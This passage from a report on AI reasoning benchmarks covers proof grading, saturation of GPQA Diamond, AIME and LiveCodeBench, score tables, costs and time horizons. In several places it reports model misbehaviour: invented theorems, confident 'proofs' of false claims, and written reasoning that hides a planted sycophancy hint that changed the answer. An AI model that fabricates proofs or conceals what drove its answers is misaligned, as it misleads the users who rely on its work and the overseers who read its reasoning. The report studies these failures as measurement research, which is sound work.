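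Part of the gap exists because IMO problems are much harder than AIME problems, not because they require proofs. GPT-5 could write good proofs when it could solve the problem. It averaged 6.8 out of 7 on the fifth problem and zero on the second and sixth. Comparing Grok 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro is more telling, because Grok 4 scored slightly higher on the AIME but got well under half as many points on the IMO. Their final answers didn't show the difference in their ability to write proofs.

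The judges' comments help explain this. Many of Grok 4's first responses were very short, and often just stated an answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't find a proof, it often cited theorems that don't exist. The group had seen invented theorems more often when it graded models on the US olympiad a few months earlier. There, models had also put boxes around whole proofs or assumed that every problem must have a numerical answer. These look like habits from training on tests with short answers, and they don't lower scores on the AIME because only the final number is graded.

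The 38% applies only to publicly available models tested under one procedure. Unreleased systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better at the time, reaching gold-medal standard on the same six problems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that the olympiad's official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for students. It recommends using existing systems of human judgement in this way, for example by submitting AI work to scientific conferences or law reviews.

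### Proofs in 2026

A year later, mathematicians were grading models on research problems. The First Proof project collects unpublished problems from mathematicians in many fields. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports on the project's second round, which tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups on ten problems. Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the solutions. They accepted a proof if any flaws were minor and easy to repair, the standard journals call "accept with minor revisions".

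ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten, depending on how strictly the borderline cases are judged. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven. It used the same OpenAI model but let it consult a "council" of other companies' models when it got stuck. In one case, an AI carried through an approach that the people who wrote the problem had considered but found too tedious. The models also produced a lot of poor material that people had to sort through. Ten problems are too few to rank the systems precisely, but they were far harder than the AIME's, and the graders judged whole arguments.

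Graders aren't always necessary, because a mathematician or a model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. A solver who claimed that 51 was the largest possible set in the invented problem would have to supply the argument about the three chains, or Lean would reject the proof. Epoch AI explains that someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Experts therefore read a few lines instead of a long argument, but a mistake in those lines could make a valid proof irrelevant.

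By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had produced computer-checked proofs of major open problems. Chandra and colleagues cite two:

- OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, released on 8 September with a formal version, shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time. This was one of the Millennium Prize problems.
- The other concerns percolation. Suppose each link in an infinite grid is open with probability p. Above a critical value of p, the open links form an infinite connected cluster. Mathematicians had conjectured that exactly at the critical value there is no such cluster, and the proof shows this in every dimension from two upwards.

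These are individual successes, and agents still fail on most problems at this level. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI systems 68 open problems, which Bloom had selected for interest and difficulty from a list of 652. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%) in Lean. Nobody had solved any of the 68 before, so a low score here reflects difficulty in discovering solutions rather than in justifying answers the model has already found.

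Today's best models don't have the gap between answers and proofs that judges saw in 2025, but a final-answer test still can't show whether another model has one. Suppose an engineer compresses a model and its AIME score stays at 80%. The compressed model may reason as well as before, or it may skip cases and rely on patterns that happen to hold. Grading a few dozen of its solutions, or having it write proofs in Lean if it can, would help show which.

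### Whether the model relied on the steps it wrote

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually led to the model's answer. A correct written solution can be unfaithful if the model constructed it to justify an answer it already had. A faithful chain of thought can contain a mistake that leads to a wrong answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tests for this in 12 models by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, including all of GPQA Diamond. One type of hint exploits sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. If a hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning gives an unrelated justification, the reasoning is unfaithful. For example, if a hint changed a model's answers to 40 questions and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 10, three quarters of those explanations would leave out what changed the answer.

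This method compares the model's answers with and without the hint, so it doesn't need a correct answer key, and a flawed GPQA question works as well as a sound one. However, it only tests whether a model admits to an influence that researchers planted. Ordinary AIME problems contain no hints, so a model that hides its use of hints may still solve them using exactly the steps it writes down.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B solved almost no AIME problems without written reasoning. It must therefore do much of the calculation in the text, though not every line necessarily matters. But it could answer some GPQA Diamond questions without written reasoning, so when it writes thousands of tokens on one of those, some of the text may be justifying an answer it could have given at the start.

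## Scores across models and years

The best published score on GPQA rose from 39% to 96% in about three years. The scores show how quickly the three tests stopped separating the best models. Developers changed the size, data, training and answer length of their models over the same period, so the scores alone can't show which change mattered most.

### The top scores since 2023

The recent figures in the table come from three groups that test other companies' models. Two of them, Vals AI (*GPQA Diamond*) and Artificial Analysis, keep public rankings. The third is MathArena, the project that Balunovic and colleagues started, and its figures come from a later paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Each model except GPT-4o was at or near the top when it came out.

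| Test | Date | Model | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (set uncertain) | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 38.8% | GPQA team |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| GPQA Diamond | Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |
| AIME 2024 | September 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3% | OpenAI |
| AIME 2024 | September 2024 | o1 | 74.4% | OpenAI |
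| AIME 2025 | 2025 | GPT-5 | 95.0% | Balunovic and colleagues |
| AIME 2026 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 97% | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
| LiveCodeBench | January 2025 | R1 | 65.9% | DeepSeek |
| LiveCodeBench | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | Artificial Analysis |
| LiveCodeBench | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.5% | Vals AI |

The first row may not be comparable with the next three. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4's score under GPQA Diamond but reports that the test has 564 questions. Diamond has 198, so the score may come from a larger version of GPQA.

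The two companies ran their own versions of LiveCodeBench, so the small fall in scores doesn't mean that models got worse. DeepSeek itself reported 93.5% for its V4 Pro model in April 2026, according to There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products. Faulty answer keys can also lower scores, as they did for Claude Fable 5 on the 100 recent problems that Gao and colleagues checked.

Other AIME results are slightly higher than the one in the table. Vals AI's *AIME* put Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 98.1% in April 2026, and LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, lists a best score of 99.2% on AIME 2026.

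### 138 models on the same questions

Vals AI ran 138 models on GPQA Diamond, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and 26 scored at least 90%. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models near that level must differ by about 4 points for the gap to be convincing, and 20 models are within 4 points of the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models' scores still differ widely. GPT-5 Nano scored 63.4%, GPT-5.4 Nano 77.5% and Qwen 3.8 27B 88.9%.

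Some models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. Comparing the two modes gives a rough idea of how much long reasoning contributes:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Tokens per question, off | Tokens per question, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% | 1,760 | 13,570 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 1,960 | 10,490 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% | 2,490 | 9,400 |
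| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 85.4% | 2,880 | 6,770 |

Turning thinking on raised these scores by 4 to 23 points. But even with thinking off, Claude Opus 4.5 beat o1, which scored 73.2% in the same tests. Long reasoning therefore explains only part of the rise on GPQA Diamond. Newer models also know more, or reason better when their reasoning is short.

The newest models also write less. Claude Opus 4.6 used 20,640 tokens per question and Opus 5 used 5,000, while the score rose from 89.7% to 93.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used 23,570 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 4,840 and scored 3.5 points higher. The effort settings may have differed between runs. Still, the strongest models now seem to need fewer tokens on GPQA Diamond than the small DeepSeek model in the first section, which averaged about 10,000.

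Two results near the bottom of the list look like faults in the testing. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 34.9% after using 13,590 tokens per question, while the same company's Mistral Large 3 scored 68.4%. Laguna M.1 scored 27.0%, close to random guessing, although the related Laguna XS.2 scored 55.1%. Vals AI's software recognises an answer only if it is given in one of a few fixed phrases, so these models may have run out of tokens or worded their answers differently.

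The same score has also become much cheaper. At the prices Vals AI lists, o1 cost up to 30 cents per question, while Grok 4 Fast with thinking on scored higher for about a third of a cent. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured this trend more carefully in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025 for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond or a mock AIME fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, though the factor was 31 for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

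Over the same period, the cost of running a whole test stayed flat or rose, because developers kept releasing larger models that reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues want testers to publish costs with scores, because a gain of a few points is a smaller practical advance when the model used far more computation to achieve it.

### Testers retire the three tests

Balunovic and colleagues warned in 2025 that contests with short answers might stop being useful as early as 2026, and that is roughly what happened. Vals AI has archived AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, citing saturation, and no longer runs them on new models. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench as "legacy" evaluations and excludes them from the index it uses to rank models.

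The current version of that index combines nine tests. Six let the model use tools, for example to work in a computer terminal or change code in a real software project, and these six make up 70% of the index. The replacements are harder, but some are even smaller than GPQA Diamond. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. One of the physics tests has only 40 problems.

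Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that a whole way of building tests had run out. The usual recipe was to use only text, choose answers that are easy to mark, and set problems that human experts can solve in a few hours. Models now do too well on most tests of this kind. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one part of the recipe:

- Tests could use pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step in the manual each part was first used. The best models got about 40% right.
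- Tasks could take much longer. A model might play a series of card games and have to improve as it goes, or write a compiler that works as well as the ones programmers use.
- People could judge work that software can't mark, such as an article about a dataset.
- Problems could be beyond human experts. Software can sometimes check a solution to an open mathematics problem even though nobody has found one.

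Epoch AI still sees a use for reasoning tests. When an agent fails at a practical task, the cause might be poor reasoning, a badly used tool or a misunderstanding of the request. A separate reasoning test can help distinguish these causes if it is hard enough for the model.

### Who still reports them

Developers of open models kept publishing these scores in 2026. The website There's An AI For That lists LiveCodeBench results from April 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Google reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4. Gemma 4 scored 80.0%. Reflection, an American company, included an AIME 2026 score in the documentation for its open model Beam 1.0. The website LLM Reference consulted that documentation in October 2026 and took the score from a column for the 16-bit version, which suggests that Reflection also tested a more compressed version.

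The 35 models that LLM Reference tracks on AIME 2026 score from 29.3% to 99.2%, so the test is still useful for comparing weaker models. *Beyond Benchmarks* likewise recommends AIME and HMMT for smaller models and for measuring the effect of new methods, but not for ranking the best models. Compression researchers use the tests for these purposes.

### A study of saturation in 60 tests

Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated if the leading models' scores are too close to separate and also near the highest level anyone has observed. If the scores are close but still have room to rise, they call the test stagnated. A later advance may separate the models' scores again.

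To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error to get R, then calculate

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues found an index of at least 0.7, which they call high, for 29 of the 60 tests. LiveCodeBench's index was 0.77, even though its maintainers had kept adding new problems.

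But the result depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate the analysis. This treats GPQA Diamond's 198 questions as if there were only 14. The table applies both methods to the top five scores in their paper and to those on Vals AI's final list:

| Top five on GPQA Diamond | Gap between first and fifth | Index with 14 questions | Index with 198 questions |
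|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4.8 points | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| September 2026 | 1.5 points | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Both methods show GPQA Diamond becoming more saturated, but only the first gives it a high index in 2025. Akhtar and colleagues compared the two methods across all 60 tests. Switching to the full number of questions left the order of the tests much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half the tests are saturated.

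They also looked for features that make a test last longer:

- **Age.** About 43% of tests less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The trend in the average index was not statistically significant, although age was one of the most consistent predictors in a model that combined all the features.
- **Size.** Larger tests were less saturated. Part of this is built into the formula, because the same gap between models counts for more when there are more questions.
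- **Expert authors.** Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. GPQA and AIME both had expert authors, so this can only delay saturation.
- **Hidden questions.** Keeping the questions private made no clear difference. But only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to rule out a useful effect.

Hiding a test's questions can still prevent a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't prevent saturation, because a model that is good enough at the task can score near the maximum on a test it has never seen.

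Deveci and Ataman used a simpler definition in their review of 52 tests, counting a test as solved once any model reached 80%. By August 2025, models had solved 27 of them, and 23 of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. Developers also tended to stop reporting a test once their models did well on it, which makes it hard to compile long histories and even harder to compare companies.

### Do different tests rank models the same way?

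If several tests rank models in the same order, one of them may be enough for a rough comparison. Balunovic and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.8 among AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, a contest run by students at Carnegie Mellon University. A rank correlation of 1 would mean two tests put all the models in the same order.

AIME and CMIMC rankings agree less among models of similar ability. For the twelve models in the paper's main table, the rank correlation is about 0.59. GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came second on AIME with 93.3% but ninth on CMIMC with 71.3%. Including much weaker models raises the correlation, because they score below the leaders on almost any mathematics test.

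Two tests can also rank models in the same order while their scores suggest very different levels of ability. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports these results for seven models. The first column averages AIME 2026, HMMT and two sets of harder contest problems. The last comes from BrokenArXiv, a test that gives models false claims to prove, made by altering claims from recent mathematics papers. A model gets credit for identifying a claim as false or acknowledging that it can't prove it.

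| Model | Short-answer problems | US olympiad proofs, 2026 | False claims handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 9.2% |

For these seven models, scores in the first column have a rank correlation of 0.86 with those in the second and 0.75 with those in the third. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 78% of the short-answer problems but also claimed to prove nearly all of the false statements. A mathematician relying on its contest score would have had no warning of this. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro on short answers but was much better at proofs.

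### One ability or several?

Researchers often combine many tests into a single measure of ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for mathematics, using contest problems from MathArena, a mock AIME and harder tests. In its statistical model, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, provided that the tests have enough models in common.

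The formula gives each model only one ability score, so its single ranking isn't evidence that only one skill exists. A model that is excellent at geometry and poor at counting problems gets a score in between.

Scores on two tests can be highly correlated across models even if training for one doesn't improve the other. Suppose a developer releases three models, each with more computing power and better training data in both mathematics and chemistry than the last. They score 40%, 65% and 90% on a mathematics test and 45%, 60% and 88% on a chemistry test. The scores are almost perfectly correlated, but extra training in mathematics alone might not improve the chemistry score. Similarly, children's vocabulary and running speed both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child faster.

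Changing one thing about a model can reveal differences between the benchmarks that a correlation across ordinary models would not, because developers usually improve all three scores together. For example, the small model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a tight token limit lost far more on AIME than on GPQA Diamond or LiveCodeBench.

Epoch AI also used its measures to check whether progress had sped up. On three of the four, including the mathematics index, reasoning models made a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that the other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and developers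 can easily train models to improve, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

### What a high score predicts about other work

METR compared several kinds of task by how long they take people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half of the time. If a task takes a person t minutes and the model's horizon is h minutes, the model's chance of success is roughly

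1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))),

with an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice tests. The number β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and METR uses 0.6 where it can't estimate β from the data. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then complete 65% of 50-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute ones.

In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on GPQA, contest mathematics, LiveCodeBench and METR's own software tasks. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web page, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. If a model had a horizon of 100 minutes in mathematics and 2 minutes in computer use, the formula would give it about a 3% chance of completing a 100-minute computer task. High scores on GPQA and AIME in 2025 therefore didn't mean that a model could fill in a long series of web forms. The computer-use horizon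 was doubling about as fast as the others, so models have probably become much better at these tasks since then.

Some of the estimates are rough. For the AIME, one METR researcher, who had taken the exam four times, estimated how long each question takes by assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. On GPQA Diamond, the strongest models did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, so their scores can't be reliably converted into a task length.

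METR expects tests in general to be easier than real work in the same field. A test has to be cheap to run and mark, which also makes it easy for developers to train models on similar tasks. Real work also depends on knowledge that a test leaves out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project.

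METR could not tell from its 2025 comparison how large the gap was between models' performance on tests and on real work, or whether they were improving at the same rate on both. To find out how well GPQA or AIME predicts performance on a particular kind of work, researchers would need to give many models the same real tasks and compare the results with the models' scores on those tests.
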